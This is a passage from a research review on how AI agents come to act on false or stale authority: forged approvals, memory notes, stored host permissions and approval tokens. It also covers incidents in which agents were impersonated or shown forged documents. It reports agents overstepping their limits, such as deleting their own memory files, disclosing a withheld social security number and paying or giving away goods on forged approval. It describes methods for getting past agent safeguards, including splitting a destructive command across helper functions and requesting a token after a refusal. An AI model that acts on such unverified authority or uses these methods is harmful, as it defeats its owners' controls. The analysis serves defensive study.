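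These rates are weak evidence of how often agents drift in ordinary use, and Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut. Half of those runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may help explain why that model has the highest rate in the table. Some of the limits are also unstated professional norms, which an agent could misjudge in good faith. People who checked 20 of the tasks by hand judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

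In most cases of drift, the agent collected too much data early in the task. In a smaller group, it widened its assignment or carried on for too long later in the task. Many agents went too far almost immediately, which counts against the idea that they start out careful and gradually lose track of their limits.

The shortcuts tempt the agent through remarks in tool results that make a forbidden step seem natural. Cao and colleagues argue that this separates drift from prompt injection, because the remarks contain no instruction. By that test, the forged approval wouldn't be an injection either. The difference is that the thief wrote a false statement to get paid. In both cases, the agent reads something that makes a forbidden action look reasonable and has to decide whether it has permission.

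An experiment on false approvals needs a comparison condition without them. If an agent paid held invoices in 50% of ordinary sessions and 55% of sessions with a forged note, the note would account for only five percentage points. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used neutral emails for this comparison.

### What one message leaves out

In a typical single-prompt attack, one piece of text contains the whole plan. For example, a web page might tell an agent to forward its user's emails, and a filter could detect the attack by scanning that page. In a longer attack, the meaning of a message can depend on what came before it.

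*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to run a destructive command. In two early turns, the user has the agent create helper functions that each return one fragment of the command. In the last turn, the user asks the agent to combine their outputs. The early requests do no damage, and the last one names the helpers without showing the fragments, so a filter that judged each message separately would never receive the full command. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason why checks on individual actions fail on MT-AgentRisk, where six open-weight models completed 84% of the harmful tasks without a defence.

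The forged note depends on earlier turns in a different way, because in a session with no $48,000 invoice it would be a puzzling remark about a payment nobody had requested. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes more broadly that an agent's own actions can lead it into states where further risky actions become more likely. Holding the payment was the right decision, so it fits this hypothesis only loosely, but it left the agent waiting for exactly the information that the thief supplies.

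The table compares what a filter could learn from one message with what it could learn from the whole session.

| Failure | One message shows | The whole session shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command in a web page | The command | The command, and that the user never asked for it |
| Harm split over several requests | One harmless-looking part | The harmful plan |
| Drift with no attacker | An ordinary tool call | A call beyond the limits, if someone stated them |
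| False approval after a correct hold | A plausible note | A rule, a hold and a note that seems to satisfy the rule |

When harm is split over several requests, a filter with the full history has all the evidence it needs, even if it has trouble connecting the requests. In the invoice case, the full history would give a careful reader reasons for suspicion, such as the new bank details and the unknown author, but it would look the same if the director had really agreed. A defence that does well on MT-AgentRisk may therefore do nothing about a forged approval.

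Long attacks can also be easier to spot than their descriptions suggest. *ROPE* (2026), a paper on a defence against injection, says that no single tool output looks adversarial in attacks like Jiang and colleagues'. Yet when Jiang and colleagues ran a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in retrieved text, the success of their long injections fell from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3 and from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o. In their published example, the planted text imitates user turns and system errors, which explains how a classifier could catch it. The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so the classifier may also have flagged a lot of harmless text. Still, the result shows that spreading an attack over several turns doesn't hide it if the individual pieces look like injections. The approval note has no such features for a classifier to detect.

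### The sequence that these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments compares a false approval in a single turn with the same false approval read later in a session, after the agent has correctly withheld the action for lack of approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's scenarios have a control without history, but no attacker. Jiang and colleagues include an outside attacker and a one-shot control, but the control uses a different attack and the agent hasn't already withheld the action. In MT-AgentRisk, the attacker is the user, and the task itself is dangerous regardless of who has approved it.

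A direct test would need at least four kinds of session, all with the same invoice, rule and note:

| Session | Agent has already held the payment | Unrelated turns before the note |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | Yes | None |
| C | No | Eight |
| D | Yes | Eight |

Session A is the single-turn control, in which the agent finds the note while handling the clerk's first request. Comparing A with B would show whether an earlier hold makes the agent more careful or more ready to accept the note, and comparing A with C would show the effect of session length. If D differed from A by more than the sum of those two effects, the hold and the length would be reinforcing each other. D most closely resembles the invoice case, which combines a hold with some unrelated work.

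The test would also need about 200 sessions of each kind to detect a rise in wrongful payments from 10% to 20% by the usual standards, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Rashidi had 20 at each position. The sessions would need to vary in their invoices, suppliers and wording, since 200 runs of one scenario would mostly measure how the agent reacts to that scenario.

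Each kind of session would need a version with no note, to measure drift, and one with a real approval that the agent could confirm in the payment system. Without real approvals, an agent that never paid a large invoice would get a perfect score. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 2,852 tasks in which persistent users try to talk agents into harmful actions, similarly includes actions that the agent is authorised to take within the same hostile conversations, so researchers can tell an agent that distinguishes between requests from one that refuses everything.

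## Studies of approvals carried forward in memory, permissions and tokens

Each session in that test would start with a blank record. A payments agent in daily use usually starts with something left over from earlier work, which may include an approval that has lost some of its conditions. Such an approval can take three forms:

| Form | Example | What decides whether it covers a later payment |
|---|---|---|
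| Memory note | A record that the director allows payments to a supplier up to $50,000 | The model, when it reads the note |
| Stored permission | A rule that the payment tool needs no further confirmation | The host, before it executes the call |
| Approval token | A string of characters from an approval service | The payment system, when it receives the call |

A more careful model might question a doubtful note in memory, but it can rarely question a stored permission, because the host applies it after the model has written its tool call and normally doesn't show the permission to the model. Approvals stored in memory, permissions and tokens can therefore fail in different places, and a company that replaces its model may fix one form without fixing the others.

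### How memory came to permit what nobody had allowed

An agent that works for months can't reread everything it has seen, so the host has a model condense the history into notes. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested whether these notes stay accurate when permissions change. "Endogenous" means that the error comes from inside the system, and the histories they used contain no attacker.

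The researchers prepared 36 fictional workplace histories, 12 in procurement, 16 in cybersecurity and 8 in finance. Claude Opus 4.8 helped write them, and the researchers revised them by hand. Each procurement history has 65 to 84 turns of chat, email, purchasing tickets and supplier messages, divided into five or six blocks. An approver gives a buyer permission to make certain purchases and later narrows, withdraws or replaces that permission. Other people and systems also mention the permission, sometimes in its old form, but have no authority to change it.

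One model, the writer, turns the history into a memory. In some runs it reads the whole history at once, and in others it works incrementally, seeing only its previous memory and the next block, as it would in a working agent. A second model, the executor, then receives the memory and a request, but never the history. In procurement it can place the order, ask for authorisation or decline. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the amount or the category of goods, so that only one is allowed.

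The researchers detected errors with a hidden ledger, an ordinary program that replays the approver's valid decisions and works out what is allowed at the end. In one memory format, called typed, the writer fills in fixed fields for the buyer, supplier, category, amount and dates, so a program can compare what the memory permits with what the ledger permits. If the memory allows a requested action that the ledger forbids, the researchers count this as false authority. They can do this before any executor acts and without another language model to interpret the notes. Free-text memories don't allow this check, so for those they measured only what the executor did.

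In one of their cases, an approver lets a buyer order up to $6,000 of lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later restricts the permission to lunches. An entry in the purchasing system then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry describes the supplier and doesn't authorize any purchases, but the writer copies the category into the permission. When a $6,000 order for reception refreshments arrives, the executor checks its memory and places the order.

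The table shows how often executors carried out forbidden requests, across seven writers, two executors and three runs of each combination.

| Memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Free text, incremental | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Typed, whole history at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Typed, incremental | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |

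Incremental updating caused most of the errors, because a memory writer that is given only its previous memory has to build on any mistake in it, while one with the whole history can work out the final state afresh. In a related procurement test, a memory that was wrong after one update was still wrong after the next in 97% to 98% of cases.

Surprisingly, typed records did worse than free text. Free text seemed safer partly because its memories also lost real permissions. In procurement, executors carried out 96.2% of the allowed requests with typed records but 83.2% with incremental free text, because the software discarded about half of the free-text updates for exceeding the size limit.

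For typed incremental memory in procurement, the final records contained false authority for 25.9% of the forbidden requests, and the executors carried out 26.6% of them. The two rates were also within one percentage point of each other in cybersecurity and finance. This suggests that the executors mostly acted on authority recorded in memory and seldom carried out forbidden requests without it.

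### A replay with a corrected memory

Cerruti and colleagues ran a more direct test, because two similar percentages don't prove that one causes the other. They gave an executor each typed memory that contained false authority, along with the forbidden request. Then they repeated the request with the same executor but replaced the memory with the correct record from the ledger.

In procurement, the executors carried out the forbidden action in 124 of 126 trials with the faulty memory and 1 of 126 with the correct one. Across all three fields, the figures were 386 of 390 (99.0%) and 1 of 390. Only the memory differed, so this is among the clearest evidence of a cause in this literature. The researchers had checked beforehand that both executors made no mistakes when their memory was accurate.

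Swapping one executor model for the other, with the same memories, changed the rate of unauthorised action by less than one percentage point in each field. Neither model had any evidence that its memory was wrong. A faulty record of a cancelled permission can be identical to a faithful record of a real one. This is another case of the two indistinguishable states in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, but here the agent's own memory produced the false state.

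Giving executors the full raw history worked in procurement, where they carried out none of 72 forbidden requests. But in cybersecurity they carried out 43 of 128 (33.6%), far more than with any of the memories in the table. An accurate short record seems easier to act on than a long history from which the model has to work out the current rules.

The experiment has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Its histories are more orderly than office correspondence, and each has only one recognised kind of approver. The executor always gets the whole memory, whereas many real agents search a large store and may retrieve the wrong note. The figures are therefore little evidence of how often this happens in companies, but they show that it can happen when nobody is attacking and the model that finally acts is behaving sensibly.

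### Restatements and failed updates

Cerruti and colleagues identified the update that introduced each false permission into the memory and had three language models judge what went wrong. According to the judges, 815 of the 819 procurement failures occurred because the writer changed the permission to match different terms that somebody without authority, or an automated status line, had restated or implied.

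In one case, a buyer had permission to buy computing and storage credits up to $9,500. A note from supplier management and two lines from the purchasing system mentioned an $18,000 figure, which a data migration had copied from before the limit changed. The writer raised the limit to $18,000 and added managed support to the list of goods. It cited all three messages as sources, although none authorised anything. The executor then placed two orders that the real permission didn't cover.

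The payments agent could make this mistake even if no thief were involved. Suppose the director lets it pay a supplier up to $50,000, then reduces the limit to $10,000 in March. In April, a purchasing assistant writes in a ticket that the supplier "has a $50,000 limit", which she remembers from last year. If the memory writer updates the memory from her remark, the agent will pay the $48,000 invoice in May, and the memory will contain a record of the $50,000 limit with a source attached.

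To isolate the effect of such remarks, the researchers generated 108 procurement histories in groups of three. The histories in a group were identical except that zero, two or four later messages repeated the superseded permission. False authority appeared for 0.5% of forbidden requests when there were no repeats, 17.5% when there were two and 13.4% when there were four. Four repeats were therefore no worse than two, though the fall from 17.5% to 13.4% may be chance because each writer processed these histories only once.

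False authority was also about three times as common when the approver had amended a permission (18.5%) as when she had revoked it and issued a new one (6.4%). The comparison is only suggestive, because these histories also differed in other ways. Still, a writer may find it easier to keep track of a cancelled permission than of one that remains in a reduced form.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, 503 of the 529 failures came from rejected updates. A duty officer signs a new list of permissions that replaces the old one, and the writer usually understands it. But the memory software accepts an update only if it has the right format and fits within a size limit. After a rejection, the writer gets one more attempt, and if that fails too, the software keeps the previous memory. In one case, the writer correctly planned to remove a permission for one computer system and add one for another. It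 first tried to delete an item that didn't exist, and its second update was too long. The old permission therefore stayed in memory, and the executor later installed a patch on a system it no longer had permission to touch.

Both the model and the software contribute to these failures. The model misinterprets a restatement even though it has the message in its input. In a failed update, the model interprets the message correctly but writes its change badly, and the software creates a security problem by continuing to use the old permission. The size limit also mattered. In a test with four of the writers, doubling it cut unauthorised actions in cybersecurity from 12.5% to 1.6%. In procurement, a larger limit made no clear difference, as expected if the writer had misinterpreted a message.

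For the $48,000 invoice, a failed update would mean that the director approved the payment and then withdrew her approval, but the memory never recorded the withdrawal. Because her original approval was real, a check on who gave it would succeed, but the agent would still be wrong to pay.

### When a hold turns into a permission

A memory writer may also read the agent's logs of its own actions. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues added a log line to the history stating the executor's decision, then had the writer update the memory before the next request. A control group had the same number of updates, but with an empty notice instead of the decision. After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control group.

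Some of these records came from requests that the agent had correctly declined to carry out. In one run, the executor received an unauthorised $5,700 order for coffee service and referred it to a person. The log recorded the referral with the buyer, supplier and amount, and the writer turned that entry into an active permission for the order.

This is relevant to the payments agent because its report in turn 1 contains the same kinds of information. It names the invoice, the amount and the director, and says that the payment awaits her approval. A writer that kept these details but mistook the status could record a false approval even if no attacker had claimed one. In the experiment, feeding an agent its own log had a small effect on safety and mostly made the agent less useful. After three rounds, unauthorised actions were 2.7 percentage points more common than in the control group, while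 the share of allowed requests that the executor carried out was 14.3 points lower.

### Claims that lose their source

A forged approval is visibly unreliable at first because it comes from a ticket that strangers can write in. Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that a summary can keep the claim that somebody authorised an action but omit that nobody had verified the claim.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this loss with 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same statement comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as an outside report or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopts it. A later task needs the statement, and the agent should act on it only if it came from the user. A memory writer fails if its record of the unadopted statement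 permits more than the source did. For example, it might record a report that the user lives in Seattle as fact, which a later agent could use to change her profile.

The researchers combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing memory systems. The failure occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination avoided it only because the model omitted the outside statement all 350 times.

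On average, writers gave the outside statement too much authority in 17.8% of cases. This failure rate is low mainly because they kept the statement in only 26.0% of cases. When they kept it, they gave it too much authority about two thirds of the time. A company whose agent needs to remember approvals can't rely on these omissions for safety. When the researchers marked the statement as one that the writer had to keep, the failure rate under the plainest instructions rose from 21.6% to 55.8%.

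Zhan and colleagues then gave agents the later task along with memories with the source missing. On average, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. Because the researchers supplied these memories themselves, this figure measures how often agents fail once the source is gone, not how often a whole system fails. The rate was 16.9% in a test of one complete system, which wrote its own memories, searched them and then acted.

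In the invoice case, the thief's note might enter memory as "according to a ticket, the director has approved the new bank details" or just as "the director has approved the new bank details". A model asked for a short summary might well leave out "according to a ticket" as unimportant. Those words could still lead the agent to check the approval a month later, and without them the entry gives it no reason to.

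However, the benchmark's rule is simpler than the clerk's. It counts a statement as permission only if it came from the user and not through a tool. The finance director isn't the user, so her real decision would normally reach the payments agent through a tool, perhaps as a record in the payment system. The rule wouldn't count that decision either. To tell her decision from a false one, the agent's memory would have to record which tool a statement came from and who could write to that tool.

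### Permissions that the host stores

Many agents ask their user to confirm a risky action and offer to remember the answer. If the user agrees, the host saves a rule that allows similar later actions without asking. Such a rule becomes residual authority when it still works after the task that justified it ends. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what agents keep between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. The literature describes ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change or let them expire.

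In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of eight coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, to see what each one keeps after a user approves an action. They then tested their reading of the code by creating approvals and changing one detail of the approved action at a time.

| Agent | What it stores | What it compares with a later action |
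|---|---|---|
| Goose | A rule that allows actions | The name of the tool |
| Gemini CLI | A rule that allows actions | The program that the command runs |
| Codex | A rule that allows actions | The opening words of the command |
| OpenCode | A rule that allows actions, within one project | The exact command |
| Cline | A setting | The type of capability |
| Continue | A setting | The policy for the tool |
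| OpenHands | Permission within one conversation | No finer detail |
| Aider | A rule that refuses actions | The question it put to the user |

These differences are large in practice. If a Gemini CLI user lets it change who can read a certain file and tells it to remember the approval, the agent stores only the name of the program that changes file access, so it can later run that program on other files without asking. Goose applies a remembered approval for one command to every command that goes through the same tool. The user is asked about a specific action, but her answer may create a far broader rule.

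Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly such rules build up during harmless work. They calculated what share of the actions that need approval on a new installation would pass without a request for approval after earlier tasks. With Goose, the share was 100% after one task. With Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks. The measurement involved no attacker, and the figures depend only on the hosts' rules and the ordinary tasks, not on the models' judgement.

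In one version of the payments agent, the host asks the clerk to confirm each payment. On Monday she confirms $900 for stationery and tells the host not to ask again. If the host stores only the name of the payment tool, it will let the $48,000 payment through on Thursday without asking her. If it stores the supplier, the payment may still pass, because the invoice comes from a supplier the company has paid before. If it stores the receiving account as well, the new bank details will trigger a confirmation request. This rule would still let through a second payment to a stored account, such as one for a duplicate of an old invoice.

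### The same attack with and without earlier approvals

A broad permission does harm only when something leads the agent to misuse it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much such permissions add to an attack by running each attack twice, once on an agent that had kept its permissions from earlier tasks and once on an agent without them. The task, hostile text and files were the same in both runs, so any difference in success comes from the stored permissions or from ordinary variation between runs of the model.

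Their larger experiment used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents doing office work come across planted commands. The researchers wrapped the agent in software that remembered approvals by tool name, as Goose does. For each case, they sampled up to 64 harmless earlier tasks without checking whether the resulting permissions would help the attacker. The table gives the results after 64 tasks and, for comparison, the rate of attempts with no earlier tasks.

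| Model | Attempted the harmful action, no earlier tasks | Attempted it, 64 earlier tasks | Attempts the host let through, 64 tasks | Attack success, 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.3% | 47.6% | 99.5% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 99.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 36.2% | 98.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 15.4% | 100% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 100% | 0.4% |
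| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.0% |

Without earlier permissions, no attack succeeded on any model. With them, the success rate rose to as much as 35.1%. Most models were about as likely to attempt the harmful action with or without the permissions, and Gemini was less likely to attempt it with them, so the increase came from the host. After 64 tasks, the host allowed nearly everything the models tried.

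This is the clearest separation in any of these studies between the model's failure, which is attempting the harmful action, and the host's, which is letting it through. Claude Sonnet 5 was safe here because it made only one attempt in 508 cases. Its host had stopped protecting it just as completely as Gemini's had, so its users would have been relying on the model alone without knowing it.

The starting rate is zero by design, because the software withheld approval whenever a harmful action needed it, as if the user had considered the request and refused. Real users tire of repeated requests and sometimes click yes. The 35.1-point increase therefore measures the effect of stored permissions relative to a user who never makes a mistake, and the increase would be smaller relative to a tired user.

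More precise permission rules greatly reduced attack success. For GPT-4.1, the success rate after 64 tasks fell from 27.9% to 8.8% when a permission covered only a general scope, such as email to one company's domain, and to 2.9% when it covered only the exact recipient, account or file. Some attacks still succeeded because the rule recorded what the user had approved but not the task she had approved it for, so a later attack that needed the same action on the same object could still use the permission.

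The second experiment tested the real approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The approved command stayed the same, but the researchers changed something it depended on. In one case, a Goose user allowed the agent to run a script that came with the project. The researchers later added a step to the script that created a harmless marker file, and Goose ran the altered script without asking. Without the earlier approval, Goose asked for permission, the simulated user refused, and no marker file appeared.

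Over the 55 cases, keeping earlier approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three agents. Goose, which had the broadest rules, was affected most and Codex least. But precise rules are of limited use when the contents of a script change, because the command is still the one the user approved. In the two cases where this happened, success rose by 30 points even on Codex. This is the same gap between check and use as with the supplier's account on file.

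The researchers chose cases where changing the surroundings changed what the same command did, and 55 of 133 candidates passed their checks. They selected the cases before running any agents, which is good practice, but the average still covers only situations where an old approval could cause trouble, and doesn't estimate how often users encounter them.

In both experiments, the attacker exploited real permissions that were too broad, without falsely claiming approval. However, a false claim and an overly broad permission can combine. The note in the ticket leads the model to pay. The clerk might still stop the payment when asked to confirm it, but the host skips that step if it has stored her answer from Monday.

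### A token that anyone could ask for

A company might try to avoid these problems by requiring a fresh token for each sensitive action. In a security competition, Shi and Mou tested an agent in a simulated office that required such tokens. They attacked as the user, writing the agent's instructions themselves and framing the task as routine office business. Their three targets were sending a document to a compliance address, reading the chief executive's top-secret document, and reading a confidential workforce plan.

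The successful runs followed the same sequence:

1. The agent asked the document service for a protected document.
2. The service refused and indicated that the request lacked an authorisation.
3. The agent asked a separate approval service for access, and that service issued a token.
4. The agent repeated its request with the token, and the document service accepted it.

The real approval service issued the token, which named an approver and a broad type of resource. The run records contain no check that the approver had authority over the particular document, or that the token covered what the agent then did with it.

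Shi and Mou repeated their original attack nine times. The agent obtained and used a token in all nine runs and completed the exact task in eight. In the ninth, it used the token to open the document but then called up the access log instead of exporting the file, so the attack failed because of the agent's error rather than a safeguard.

They also removed four parts of the attack one at a time, with three runs for each version: an auxiliary skill file, the wording that made the request sound routine, the guidance to ask for a token, and the instruction to stop when the task was done. The attack succeeded in all 12 runs. The version without the token guidance is the most informative, because the agent still went to the approval service by itself. The refusal had specified what was missing, and the agent apparently treated this as an ordinary obstacle.

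Three successes in three runs are weak evidence about any one part. Even if the true success rate were 37%, all three runs would succeed about one time in twenty. But the pattern across all the document runs makes it likely that the services mattered more than the attacker's phrasing. In two other runs, with tasks that didn't involve documents, the agent never obtained a token this way and the attack failed.

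Both the agent and the services contributed, but the services were in a better position to prevent the outcome. After the refusal, the agent asked only how to get past it, when it could have asked whether this user should have the document at all. If the document service had checked the approver, the document and the purpose, the attack should have failed however naive the agent was. A more suspicious agent would still leave the same gap open to any other program that could request a token. Shi and Mou expect such service checks to work but didn't test them. Their evidence also comes from three targets in one benchmark, whose services they didn't design, and real approval systems may be much stricter.

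If the payments agent's company had services like these, the payment system would refuse the $48,000 payment in turn 1 because it lacked an approval token. The agent could then request a token in the director's name, receive it and pay, without any note in a ticket and without the director knowing. Checking the host's log might not reveal the problem. When a tool record is forged, the log lacks the lookup described in the record, but here the log would contain a real refusal, a valid token and a real payment.

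## Incidents and developers' reports from deployed systems

Shi and Mou's approval service was part of a simulated office, and Choi and colleagues attacked shipping products only to show it was possible. Agents in real use have also treated words alone as authorization. Three cases are documented well enough to follow: a two-week trial of personal agents in a research laboratory, a wave of account takeovers through Meta's support assistant, and a vending machine that an Anthropic model ran in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Only the Meta case involved hostile outsiders, as the organisers of the other two had invited people to cause trouble.

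### An impostor in a new channel

The laboratory trial, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), gave six agents email accounts, file storage and access to a command line, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also tested. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but it would also talk to any non-owner.

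One case began, like the held invoice, with a correct refusal. A non-owner repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The non-owner changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel, but Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused again. The non-owner then opened a new private channel with Ash under the false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the impostor as Chris because of the name and tone. At the impostor's request, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

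Ash's case resembles the payments agent's in sequence, but Ash resisted while its refusal was in its context and gave in once the refusal was out of reach in another channel. The payments agent still has the hold in its context when it pays. Ash's case therefore shows how an agent can lose access to its earlier refusal, but it is not evidence that a refusal still in the context makes a later claim more convincing.

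Ash could have caught the impostor in the private channel too if it had been given Chris's user ID, because Discord supplies the same ID everywhere. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, though they note that this works only on platforms that have such an ID. The weakness evidently remained after the two weeks ended, when another researcher used the same impersonation to report a made-up emergency. Ash emailed all its contacts an accusation against a named person, and within minutes several recipients were asking what was going on.

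Other non-owners tried other ways of claiming authority:

| What the non-owner presented | What happened |
|---|---|
| A story that the owner's whole team would be emailing the agent for help with a project | The agent disclosed the owner's emails, including a planted bank account number |
| A rulebook on a web page that the non-owner could edit | The agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down |
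| An email from someone claiming to be the real owner, locked out by an impostor | Two agents refused |
| Text laid out as system settings or administrator tags | The agent refused more than 14 variations |

The agent in the first row had refused a direct request for the social security number in one of those emails. When the same person asked for the text of the emails, it sent them all, including the number. Nobody had offered it new permission in between. An agent can reverse a correct refusal just because somebody describes the same action differently, so a log in which an agent holds a payment and later makes it doesn't prove that a false approval caused the payment.

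The rulebook is closer to an approval. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the page and later added special days with their own rules, including one on which Ash could send professional emails on request without anyone's permission. Such a rule is more powerful than a forged approval because it removes the need for approval. Ash could have asked Chris whether he had agreed to any of these rules, or compared the page with the version it had helped to write. As with the supplier's account on file, the stored reference stayed the same while somebody changed what it pointed to.

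The two agents in the third row did try to verify the claim by asking their owner, Andy, on Discord, and he replied that he was still himself. This was true, but a thief in control of his account would have given the same answer, so the check couldn't show which of them was replying. The agents also rejected every other proof that the supposed owner offered. Rejecting it was right in this case, but an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain access.

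These cases are well documented, since the researchers ran the agents themselves and published the Discord logs. The cases can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, which Shapira and colleagues say was never their aim. Several people tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them thought of using a new channel, and the researchers didn't record every failed attempt. The cases also can't be used to rank the models, because the agents faced different attacks. Ash, which accepted the false Chris, used Kimi K2.5, while the two agents that rejected the false Andy used Claude Opus 4.6.

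The harm also depended on what the agents were allowed to do. Their owners had given them unrestricted command-line access and let them rewrite their own instructions, permissions that few companies would give a payments agent.

### A code sent to the attacker's own address

According to Krebs (2026), a security journalist, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant began to spread on Telegram on May 31, 2026. A video showed an attacker using a VPN to appear to be near the account holder's usual location and asking the assistant to link a new email address to the account. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the assistant then sent a verification code to the new address and offered a password reset after the attacker gave it the code.

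The attacker passed the system's check without faking anything, because the code proved only that the person in the chat controlled the new address, not that they owned the account. Sending the code to the new address was the same mistake as phoning the finance director on a number taken from the ticket. A code sent to the address already on file would have stopped the attack, unless the attacker could read the owner's email.

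The case fits the pattern of a false approval less well than it first seems. In the video, the attacker apparently didn't need to claim that anyone had authorised the change, because the request itself implied that he owned the account. There was also no earlier refusal to overcome. It is unclear how much the language model decided, since an ordinary web form that sent its codes to any address a visitor typed in would have failed in the same way.

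Hackers briefly covered the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have taken short account names that could resell for more than half a million dollars. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued a day later.

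Meta confirmed that there was a problem, but the description of how it worked rests mainly on the hackers' own video, and the company didn't answer Krebs's request for comment on the video. The hackers said that their method failed against accounts with multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that they could still request password resets on these accounts. Both may be true, since someone can request a reset without being able to complete it. If the hackers were right, the assistant couldn't bypass multi-factor login for an attacker.

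Meta had advertised the assistant partly as a defence against account takeovers. In a March post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company said the system could prevent them by noticing a combination of changes, such as access from a new location, a new password and edits to the profile. Each of these can look harmless alone. The attackers disguised their location with a VPN, so this kind of defence still depends on signals that an attacker can't fake.

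### A forged decision by the board

The vending machine incident most resembles the invoice case, because the agent resisted until somebody showed it a document. The AI Incident Database dates the installation to mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the experiment in the Wall Street Journal, and To Vima republished her account. An agent called Claudius, instructed to make a profit, ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic supplied the model, and the startup Andon Labs built the rest.

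The first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed the rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told the agent it had broken that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero. Around this time it had a deficit of more than $1,000.

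Anthropic replaced the model with Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long then gave it a forged document about the company's legal purpose and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and temporarily stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After they discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

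The note in the ticket said that the approver had agreed, whereas the forged minutes said that a higher body had taken away the approver's job. The payments agent would face a similar attack if a ticket said that the finance director had left and her approval was no longer needed. A rule that names an approver is therefore secure only if the agent has reliable information about who holds the post.

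Seymour was supposed to be the safeguard, but its information about the board's decision came from Claudius, which had got it from Long. Two agents relying on the same forged document provide little more protection than one. The minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members, so checking with the board would have meant asking the journalists who were trying to bring the machine down. Anthropic or Andon Labs could have given a reliable answer, because they had set up the business and knew it had no such board.

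Stern's account doesn't show whether the earlier turns contributed to Claudius's failure. Anthropic and Andon Labs told her that the agent might have failed because its context had filled up with instructions, conversations and history, which made it easier to lose track of its goals. But the forged minutes were also a better attack than anything the staff had tried before on the second version, as far as Stern describes, and that could explain the failure instead. She mentions no test of the same minutes on a fresh copy of the agent, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

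The loss from the forgery is unknown because the $1,000 figure predates it. Stern's account is first-hand, and Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing team, confirmed the experiment in it, so there is little doubt that it took place. Graham also said this model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic treated the failures as a list of things to fix.

### The same fraud practised on people

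Criminals have long used forged authority to deceive employees. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier and persuades someone with access to the company's money to send it to the wrong account. The FBI puts reported losses at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud, and CyberScoop reports that most of the money went by wire transfer. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) reports losses of close to $2.8 billion from 21,442 complaints in 2024. That is about $130,000 per complaint, so a forged approval for a $48,000 invoice would be below the average.

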